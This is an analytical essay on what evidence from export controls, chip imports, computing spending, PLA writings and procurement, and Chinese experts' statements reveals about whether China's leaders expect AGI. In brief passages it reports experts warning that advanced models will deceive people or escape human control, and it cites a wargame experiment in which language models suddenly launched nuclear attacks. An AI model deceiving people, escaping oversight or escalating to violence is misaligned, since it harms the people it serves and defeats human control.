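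The treatment of open models suggests the same thing. The ministry would exempt technology that is already public and automatically license open-source releases. Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model through an app or an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without receiving its weights. Selling access is compatible with a fear of misuse, because the company can monitor its customers and cut them off. Automatically licensing the publication of weights is much harder to reconcile with that fear, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Officials would still get notice of a release through the licence, and they could later make licences harder to get.

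In July, regulators reportedly considered withholding some future models from the public or restricting them to domestic use. The October draft was much milder. In answers published with the draft, the ministry said it had consulted the main companies, which may explain part of the change. Between July and October, Xi had also expressed support for open-source AI while in Shanghai.

In its answers, the ministry repeats Xi's wording about keeping AI under human control, but it also uses *shikong* ("out of control") loosely. It justifies the controls on all three sectors by the need to prevent technology from getting "out of control" and spreading improperly. Since a method for making solar cells cannot pursue its own goals, the phrase must at least partly mean technology leaving China's control. That is a reason for caution in interpreting Xi's January reference to technology out of control.

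Public comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the bans and licences as proposals, though the law firm may have written it earlier. Companies have reason to release their largest models before the final rules appear. They will soon reach the size limit. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

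### Jobs

The government has begun to treat unemployment caused by AI as a serious problem. Content tests and export licences do not prevent it, because AI can cause unemployment even when it works as intended. In AI Plus, the State Council asked officials to assess the risk to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the Five-Year Plan addresses the subject in several sections. Under the plan, officials are to monitor AI's effects on the labour market, help companies keep their staff, retrain workers and support people looking for work. Early in 2026 the government also announced that it was preparing a separate policy document on AI and employment.

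These are instructions to officials, and none of them forbids companies from replacing employees with software. Existing labour law gives employees some protection. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. The company argued that AI had brought a "major change in objective circumstances", which can justify a dismissal under the Labour Contract Law. The arbitrators rejected this because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk of that decision on to its employee. The company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or find him another job.

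The authorities published the case as an example for other employers and arbitrators, which gives it influence but not the force of a national rule. If companies cannot easily dismiss people whose work AI takes over, they save less by adopting AI, which works against AI Plus's aim of speeding up adoption. Officials were willing to accept some of this drawback, although most of it falls on employers.

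Like the plan's economic targets, these measures suggest the government expects a difficult but manageable change. Retraining helps only if there are other jobs to train for, and the plan explicitly counts on AI to create some. A government that expected AI to do nearly all mental work within a decade would need ways to support people without jobs and to replace the taxes and social insurance contributions that now come from wages. The plan's employment measures do not go that far, although officials may have kept such ideas out of a public document.

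### Whether information control still comes first

Many foreign analysts think the Party fears uncontrolled information more than uncontrolled AI, and the binding rules support this view. The 2023 measures apply to services that can influence public opinion. The 2024 version of the testing standard required at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others. Even the October export draft includes tools for detecting deepfakes and, to ChinaTalk's surprise, technology for China's minority languages. Zhang and colleagues, who want the government to do more about catastrophic risks, also conclude that current rules mainly address content and security.

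However, the rules are a skewed guide to what China's leaders fear, because the CAC was already responsible for online content and extended its existing methods to generative AI. Content is also easy to test, since an inspector can ask a chatbot about a forbidden subject and read the answer. Any researchers would struggle to write 2,000 questions that reliably show whether an advanced system will stay under human control. A government could therefore fear forbidden content and loss of control equally and still produce far more rules about content.

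The newer rules cover a wider range of harms. The companion rules address dependence and suicide, and the proposed export bans address cyberattacks. Both suggest that censorship is not the government's only concern. But security agencies have long feared cyberattacks, and that fear doesn't require a belief that AI will develop goals of its own.

A better way to compare the fears is by what the government has given up for each. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the new measures had taken effect. The leadership made companies wait despite its alarm at the gap with ChatGPT. China also blocks the leading American chatbots, denying its workers some of the best tools available. The government is not publicly known to have delayed a Chinese model because it might help someone build a weapon or escape its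 developers' control.

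## Spending, chips and computing power

A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would have good reason to buy as much computing power as it could now. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, often running for months, and a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas. Heavy spending would suggest that leaders believe AI is important, because the money could have gone to pensions or warships. Light spending is harder to interpret. Leaders might doubt AI's importance, expect it to develop slowly, or simply be unable to find anyone who will sell them the chips.

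### What the two countries spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $515 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to spend about $100 billion, or about a seventh as much. Neither total is for AI alone, and Amazon's share includes its warehouses. The four Chinese companies spent about $35 billion in 2024 and just over $50 billion in 2025, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States.

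The gap is smaller relative to the companies' size. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. That was roughly 40% of its revenue, about the same share as Google's, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Tencent had spent about $1.8 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. Alibaba's spending rose 60% in a year. Chinese technology companies are investing heavily in AI, but they hope to make money from it, so their budgets are better evidence of their executives' expectations than of the Politburo's.

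Figures for public spending would be more informative, but most of the large ones are forecasts or promises. In July 2026 the NDRC, the planning agency, said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes the NDRC's spokesperson as saying that most of this would come from enterprises, which include state-owned companies as well as private ones. The five-year total is less than the four American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. It averages about $118 billion a year, which the four Chinese companies alone may nearly match, so the forecast doesn't imply a large increase in public spending.

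The computing network is also one of six infrastructure networks that the government wants to build, partly to raise domestic demand and steady economic growth. The NDRC expects about 5 trillion yuan to go to underground pipes for gas, water, drainage and heating, which is more than it expects for the computing network. A government that believes in AI could still spend more on pipes, but these proportions do not suggest an emergency programme.

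Bloomberg reported a more ambitious plan in June. The government would raise about 2 trillion yuan over five years, mainly through sovereign debt and state funds, for data centres run mostly by state-owned companies such as China Mobile. At least 80% of the technology would be Chinese. Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, stresses that officials had not confirmed the plan and it was still at an early stage. The 2 trillion yuan may overlap with the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan, so adding the two together could count some of the money twice.

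Several older commitments are firmer, though they also cover more than AI. The third national chip fund, created in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, which its shareholders pay in over several years. The fund can support any part of the semiconductor industry. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The same month, Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. In March 2025 the NDRC announced a state venture fund intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but it also covers quantum technology and hydrogen.

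| Source of money | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American companies | Over $515 billion | January to September 2026 | Spent |
| Four American companies | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Company guidance |
| Four Chinese companies | About $100 billion | 2026 | Outside estimate |
| All investors in Chinese computing networks | 4 trillion yuan | 2026–2030 | Government forecast |
| State data-centre plan | 2 trillion yuan | Five years | Press report, unconfirmed |
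| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan | Five years from 2025 | Promised financing |
| Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan | From 2024 | Registered capital |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | From 2025 | Registered capital |

### Chan's three indicators

Budgets are very ambiguous, and the government controls them less directly than the three choices Chan examined in February 2026, so those choices are a better test. Chan added that a sudden change in any of the three would deserve attention.

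| Indicator | What a state racing to AGI would do | What Chan saw in February 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Quickly let in as many Nvidia H200s as possible | A cautious balance between imports and Chinese chips | Small batches admitted; about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November |
| Computing power | Take over company data centres and pool them | A long-term project to link scattered centres | National monitoring and a shared marketplace; companies keep their centres |
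| Best models | Keep them closed to protect an advantage | Official support for open release | Still open; the draft export rules would license open releases automatically |

Chinese chips cannot yet match Nvidia's H200 for training models, although it is not Nvidia's newest chip. Chinese officials had already told companies in August 2025 to stop buying a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, because of security concerns, which left about 700,000 chips without a destination, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In December Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of each sale.

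Chinese companies ordered over two million Nvidia H200 chips, and in January 2026 Beijing reportedly approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). But very few arrived. By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but they held off buying on guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that the guidance followed unspecified changes on the American side, and that Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips have to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its share.

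In August ByteDance and Tencent finally received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Regulators wanted most of the remaining chips to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough data-centre power to run them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that the 500,000 chips Nvidia was then holding for Chinese customers would need about 625 megawatts, while all of Hong Kong's data centres together have 581. By November about 600,000 chips were in storage there, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, which CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

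Those chips can in theory perform about 600 quintillion calculations per second (600 exaflops), more than a quarter of the 2,185 exaflops that the industry ministry counted nationwide in June. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within two or three years would be unlikely to leave so much computing power in storage.

Officials did make an exception for training. CNA cites a July report that companies could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, as long as they gave priority to Chinese chips for running them. So the government does care about training frontier models and was willing to import chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, but it would not let the domestic chip industry lose its customers to speed up training.

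Chan's second indicator has moved further. In April 2026 the leadership formally made computing power one of the six national networks. By September a national platform connected services across 31 provincial-level regions and had attracted more than 10,000 business users, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced it could now monitor computing power nationwide.

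But the platform is mostly a marketplace. At the end of 2025 it could assign work to about 7% of the country's computing power (110,000 of 1.59 million petaflops), according to figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A crash programme would reserve the largest clusters for a few laboratories, whereas the platform helps thousands of customers find spare capacity. Training a single model across distant data centres is also difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The network is therefore more useful to a hospital than to a laboratory attempting a record training run, although the government could use the monitoring to locate chips if it ever wanted to seize them.

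There has been less change on open release. At the Shanghai conference in July, the leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to close their models, although the press reported that officials were considering limits. Open release is probably the weakest of Chan's indicators. While a country's models trail the best foreign ones, publishing them reveals little that the leading country doesn't already know, and it brings users and free improvements from outside, so a government racing to catch up might well allow it.

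### Scarcity or disbelief

The main objection to judging Chinese beliefs by Chinese spending is that the United States limits what China can buy. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese companies would almost certainly spend more if they could. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that even the company's three- to five-year-old graphics chips were running at full capacity. Alibaba was giving priority to customers who bought its other cloud services, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

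Chinese chips fill only part of the gap. World Journal reports that Goldman Sachs expected them to make up more than half of China's AI chip shipments in 2026. But they deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing power per watt as imported chips and require two to four times as much capital per unit of computing power. They are also scarce. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes an unverified transcript, according to which DeepSeek's founder wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000.

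This objection is mostly right about company spending. American investment is seven times as large, but that doesn't show that Chinese executives, or their government, believe in AI proportionately less. The objection is much weaker for the H200 chips, because the US government had agreed to allow their sale and the Chinese government kept them out.

China could be short of computing power even though some of its data centres sit idle. The industry ministry put the average utilisation of computing facilities at 71.4% in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) describes computing power of the wrong type, in the wrong region or available at the wrong time. A half-used data centre with old chips in the west is little help to a Hangzhou laboratory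 that needs 50,000 modern chips in one building. The idle centres are better evidence that local officials chase targets than that leaders in Beijing don't believe in AI, although a central government in a hurry would probably have stopped those officials from spreading good chips so thinly.

If China's leaders expect a long contest, their caution over imports could also come from a fear that Washington would cut off the supply. That fear looked reasonable on November 17th 2026, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The company gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

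The day before Nvidia's announcement, the US Commerce Department had issued a rule restricting another source of computing power, advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Chinese companies had been training models on these chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which was legal because the chips never entered China. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than a large training run needs.

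The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

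These changes will make Chinese spending in 2027 harder to interpret, because low purchases may result from American policy. They do not affect the evidence from most of 2026, when Washington allowed purchases and Beijing made little use of that permission. If Beijing now lets in the chips held in Hong Kong, the loss of overseas data centres would be enough to explain the decision, even if Xi's view of AGI has not changed.

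### How much computing power China has

Officials measure the country's AI computing power by adding up the theoretical speed of its chips. The industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. The total had risen to 2,592 by the end of September, according to Pogled.info's Bulgarian article *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur had forecast 2,576.5 for all of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026).

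These figures measure theoretical speed, which is a poor guide to how much work a chip does, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Goldman Sachs found that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips produce only a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as servers with Nvidia's H800, an older chip designed for the Chinese market. A total in exaflops also doesn't show whether the chips are in one cluster or spread across many small sites.

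SemiAnalysis instead counts data centres, tracking more than 60 operators and 1,000 facilities in China. It puts the country's completed centres at over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against about 56 in the United States at the end of 2026, which gives China 43% of American capacity. But the count includes ordinary servers for shops, banks and video sites, and Chinese chips do less AI work per watt. If every Chinese centre used only domestic chips, those 24 gigawatts would, by Goldman's efficiency figures, be equivalent to 2.4 to 7.2 gigawatts of imported chips, or 4% to 13% of the American total. China's AI computing power is probably between 4% and 43% of America's, since many Chinese centres use Nvidia chips and neither country's total is all for AI.

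An analyst counting China's chips can add legal imports to an estimate of domestic production, but must then guess how many chips were smuggled in and how many Chinese companies rent abroad. Reuters found documents showing that Chinese universities, laboratories and data-centre operators had obtained Nvidia's H200 chips before the United States allowed their sale, according to SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China*. One Beijing professor openly said that his laboratory had eight. American officials suspect that many more were diverted through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) links the case to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November.

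China's largest AI computing sites are growing. By September 2026 the country had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. The Five-Year Plan in March had only called for officials to study the case for ultra-large clusters, but companies went ahead without waiting for the study.

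### Whether China could hide a secret programme

If outsiders can be wrong about China's computing power by a factor of ten, the government might be able to hide a large AGI project. Chan thinks this is unlikely, partly because Chinese officials and company founders discuss AGI so openly. He points to state-supported institutes with AGI in their names in Beijing, Chongqing and Hefei, and argues that a government with a secret goal would stop people from advertising it. This argument is not very convincing, because a government can hide a project even when the field is public knowledge, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project in 1942.

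The physical evidence is better but still limited. Tom's Hardware calculates that 100,000 H200 chips need about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is only half a percent of the capacity of China's data centres, so the government could put them inside an existing commercial site. Satellite images show roofs, cooling equipment and electrical substations, but not what the chips are computing. Records of power use don't show this either, because a centre can use a great deal of electricity whether it is training a secret model or serving millions of chatbot users.

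A cluster of Chinese chips with the same computing power would be harder to hide. At Goldman's efficiency figures, it would need roughly 400 to 1,250 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Analysts would very probably notice such a site, but they might mistake it for a commercial one, since several gigawatt-scale commercial campuses are under construction.

The chips would be hard to obtain secretly. A secret cluster of 100,000 H200s would need as many chips as ten companies received in the known deliveries of about 10,000 each, at a time when every major buyer was complaining of shortages. Smuggling that many would involve many middlemen, and American investigators are already looking for them. But a general shortage could also hide a diversion. A company that receives 16,000 Huawei chips instead of 200,000 cannot tell whether the factory failed to make the rest or the army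 took them. Weak production is enough to explain the shortfall, but outsiders cannot check that for every batch.

A secret programme would also need people, and few researchers have trained frontier models. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Foreign companies and rival laboratories follow Chinese AI researchers at least as closely today. Tencent's hiring of Yao Shunyu from OpenAI was public, and he later discussed China's prospects at an open AGI conference. If dozens of people like him stopped publishing and left their companies, colleagues would notice. The government could instead recruit young graduates whom foreigners don't know, but they would have to learn to build frontier models without experienced colleagues.

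A project that relied less on chips would leave fewer of these traces. Hannas and colleagues regard two projects in Wuhan as routes to AGI. Both are supposed to learn from factories and city life, and the city's computing networks were due to reach only about 30 exaflops in 2025, around 2% of the national total at the end of that year. The Wuhan projects are public, but they show that a government could pursue AGI without a large chip budget, so spending on computing power mainly shows whether it is using the chip-heavy American method.

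Outsiders cannot rule out a secret project with a few thousand chips, perhaps inside a military institute. But such a project would have less computing power than ByteDance or Tencent, and would struggle to overtake American laboratories using the same method they use. A project large enough to overtake them that way would need chips like the H200s that Beijing left in Hong Kong.

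## Military writings and the nuclear commitment

Researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), write about AI in newspapers and technical journals that outsiders can read, and the PLA advertises online for AI products it wants to buy. Judging by both, the PLA wants AI very much, mostly for finding targets, sorting information and moving supplies.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

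"Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for war shaped by AI. The PLA's modernization programme has three stages. In the first, mechanization, the PLA acquires modern weapons. In the second, informatization, it connects them so that they produce and share data. In the third, intelligentization, AI sorts the data, speeds up decisions and runs some of the weapons.

The stages overlap. In 2017 Xi told the Party congress that the PLA should basically complete mechanization by 2020 and also speed up intelligentization, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as being on the horizon. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reviewed the writing of PLA theorists, one of whom suggested that *Star Wars* would become reality. But at the time of that review,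 the PLA still had no official definition of intelligentization and no formal plan for it.

Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, finds that the 15th Five-Year Plan includes several items that no earlier plan under Xi had, among them unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of military data resources and an "intelligentized military system". The plan also proposes "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the military faster. Much of the rest repeats earlier plans, which Tang takes as a sign that past reforms fell short. Xi's deadline for a "world-class" military is mid-century, so the programme doesn't depend on a breakthrough by 2030.

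### What military researchers write about

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most recent broad study of this literature. It covers more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals. The study found that these were mainly about the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Engineers were working on software to spot radar jamming, track ships, guess whether an approaching drone is a scout or a decoy, and plan a missile's path.

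Two officers from an air defence brigade proposed joining these steps. Commanders would issue a list of targets instead of choosing the weapon in advance, and software would assign each target to the weapon that suited it best, much as a taxi app matches passengers with drivers.

Logistics came second. Units reported using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers wrote about predicting when equipment would fail. Some imagined humanoid robots carrying 3D printers onto the battlefield to make spare parts.

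The PLA seems to have got further with using AI for logistics than for combat. Wang and colleagues found reports of units using AI for logistics and training, but only concepts for using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of drones. Tests of drone swarms have since become public. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had a system that let one person control more than 200 drones.

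Chinese military writers are frank about the PLA's weaknesses. They worry most about data, since China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has few recordings of real combat to train models on. Underwater data are especially scarce. Some writers want to fill the gaps with synthetic data, and others want models that need fewer examples. CSET's earlier study of 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 found similar complaints about data, along with doubts about sensors, military standards, testing and whether AI is trustworthy enough to use.

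AI is harder to use for command. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that recommends decisions appeals to an army with such officers, but the same officers would have to notice when the software was wrong. Military writers warn that AI can produce false information, that enemies can feed it false signals, and that commanders may stop looking at anything it doesn't show them. A PLA Daily article, summarised in The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), argued that AI should guide commanders but never replace them.

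Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, weapons of mass destruction or AI that acts outside human control, all common subjects in Western writing. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these subjects, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians.

RAND's choice of sources probably explains part of the silence. Most of its journals are technical, and an engineer writing about how to detect small drones has no reason to discuss nuclear war. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, instead read about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, and found authors who acknowledged the risks of both loss of human control and unintended escalation.

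### What the PLA buys

Buying a technology takes more commitment than writing an article about it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read a large share of them themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

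Many of the requests seem aimed at American strengths. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, track ships by combining several kinds of sensor, and calculate the orbits of satellites. It asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for software to predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. It also wanted a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

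Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI decision support partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement, so the "five incapables" may be affecting what it buys. The requests were mostly for small projects, often due within three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail.

The contracts it awarded were small too. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Tencent spent as much as that total on capital projects roughly every four days in the third quarter of 2026. The number of awards grew from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. State-owned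 defence companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA were the largest suppliers, but almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

These records are good evidence of what the PLA wants AI to do. They are much weaker evidence of how much it spends or what it has in service, because a request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product, and neither collection includes classified contracts, which could change the overall picture. The PLA probably advertises in public to reach commercial companies that don't usually work for it, so the public requests favour products that such companies can deliver quickly. It is unlikely to advertise a secret programme that it expects to be decisive in a war. The documents end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention,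 although some requests already mention DeepSeek.

### Gradual gains, and an article about AGI

Most of this activity is consistent with expecting gradual gains from better sensors, faster decisions and cheaper drones. Military writers could expect this and still hope that the gains add up to a large advantage. Wang and colleagues think that the PLA sees a rare historic chance to leapfrog the United States. Leapfrogging, like the 2030 goal in the 2017 AI plan, is about China's rank, and an army could do it through many modest improvements if its rival made fewer. Even enthusiastic articles can cite what AI already does. In a commentary on the war against Iran, PLA Daily called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare, according to the South China Morning Post, on the grounds that AI had for the first time played a part in every stage of operations, from intelligence to assessing the results.

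AGI appears very rarely, but in January 2025 PLA Daily gave a full page to Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. A contributor to the website LessWrong later translated it with the help of AI. Rong and Hu both belong to the National Defense University, the PLA's highest academy. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargame, and Xi signed an order commending him.

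Rong and Hu argue that AGI would change war far more than mechanization or informatization did, above all by speeding up science. They reject the view that AI can only improve existing weapons. They say AGI might reduce the miscalculations that cause some wars, but could also make leaders overconfident. If it favoured the attacker, each side's best defence would be to strike first. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, on the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than oneself, and an experiment in which language models playing a wargame suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They want AI to stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. They also tell the PLA to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI.

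This is the closest thing in these military sources to an expectation of a sudden, decisive advantage. It appeared in the PLA's newspaper during the period that Wang and colleagues studied, but they don't discuss it. Some Chinese officers have thought about losing control of AI.

It is harder to say how many officers agree. The article gives no date for AGI and defines it inconsistently. An editor's note defines it as intelligence on a par with humans, but the article itself calls large language models a representative form of it, a description that better fits "general-purpose AI". In an afterword on the same page, another writer says that whenever people think they have gone 90% of the way towards strong AI, they find they have barely passed 10%. The translator found no follow-up to the article, and later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

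None of these authors speaks for the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi that commands the PLA. Professors who write that AI will transform war often run the laboratories and courses that would receive more money if their superiors agreed. PLA Daily's editors check articles against the Party's positions, so publication shows that an officer could raise the danger of uncontrollable AGI in January 2025 without breaking a political rule, but not that the commission shared the concern.

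### The nuclear statement

Xi himself has made one specific commitment about military AI. On 16 November 2024, he met Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, during the APEC summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so the evidence for Xi's commitment does not come only from the American side.

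Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The United States, Britain and France had each made a similar commitment by 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

China's delay probably had more to do with nuclear diplomacy than with any wish to let a machine launch missiles. Beijing has long resisted nuclear talks with Washington, arguing that countries with much larger arsenals should disarm first. A country with fewer warheads also has more reason to keep quiet about how it controls them. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. The commitment was a single sentence in a summit summary, so Xi could make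 it without reopening those talks or revealing anything about Chinese forces.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could comply and still let AI detect an incoming attack, judge whether it was real and recommend a response. If a leader had ten minutes to decide and only the software's assessment to go on, a human would still be in control, but that would offer little reassurance. The American policy of 2022 also requires a human to take part in the critical steps that inform the president's decision. The PLA has requested software that predicts political crises, which might influence a leader long before anyone considers a launch.

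The two governments did not define "human control" or agree on any way to check it. Checking would be very difficult because inspectors would need to examine the software inside a nuclear command system, which any government would be very reluctant to show a rival.

China and the United States are not known to have repeated the nuclear commitment in a joint text since 2024. The closest they have come is an unwritten understanding on human control of military AI, which the US Treasury secretary reported in November 2026. That understanding would cover nuclear weapons and much else.

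Xi gave up very little by agreeing in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Party has insisted since Mao's time that it must command the army, and Xi has spent years purging generals for disloyalty, so he was never likely to leave that decision to AI. He could have agreed because he thinks AI makes too many mistakes, or because he thinks it may one day be too clever to control.

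## Statements by Chinese scientists, advisers and company founders

Chinese scientists and company founders talk much more freely than Xi about how capable AI might become. Several founders say they are building AGI, and some professors warn that advanced AI could deceive people or wipe them out. But these views are evidence about what the leadership thinks only if they reach the leadership, and the founders, who make the boldest predictions, generally have less access to it than the professors.

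### Scientists and advisers

Xinhua has named only two scientists who lectured to the Politburo on AI itself, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. In July 2025, three months after his lecture, Zheng described a system that takes a broad objective, breaks it into tasks, acts, and uses the results to improve its own behaviour. Qian doesn't report Zheng giving any date for AGI.

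Gao's clearest statement on AGI is the 2021 paper on its security risks. He and his co-authors told readers to prepare for an AGI era. They attributed the risks to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and conscious machines that people might not be able to control. Most of these concerns would be familiar to foreign safety researchers.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is an official adviser who has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance since 2019. In April 2026 he joined the American senator Bernie Sanders on a panel about the existential threat of AI. MIRI quotes him as saying there that international agreements on AI are "fragmented" and less effective than they should be, which gives little idea of what he expects from the technology. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was much blunter on the same panel, saying that nobody has a practical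 way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Zeng had told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. In March 2024 he said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants.

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. He also wants AI to advance. He expects large models to remain its foundation and considers robots and other embodied systems crucial if it is to understand the physical world.

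MIRI collected these warnings to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its memo leaves out experts with other priorities. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks getting useful AI to everyone matters more for China than pursuing AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence, while China uses AI to solve practical problems. Both men's views sound much closer to the State Council's than Zeng's do.

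Zhu Songchun, the founder of BIGAI, is trying to build AGI. But in an interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he said that most company figures who use the term have done no deep research and want to raise money or attract attention.

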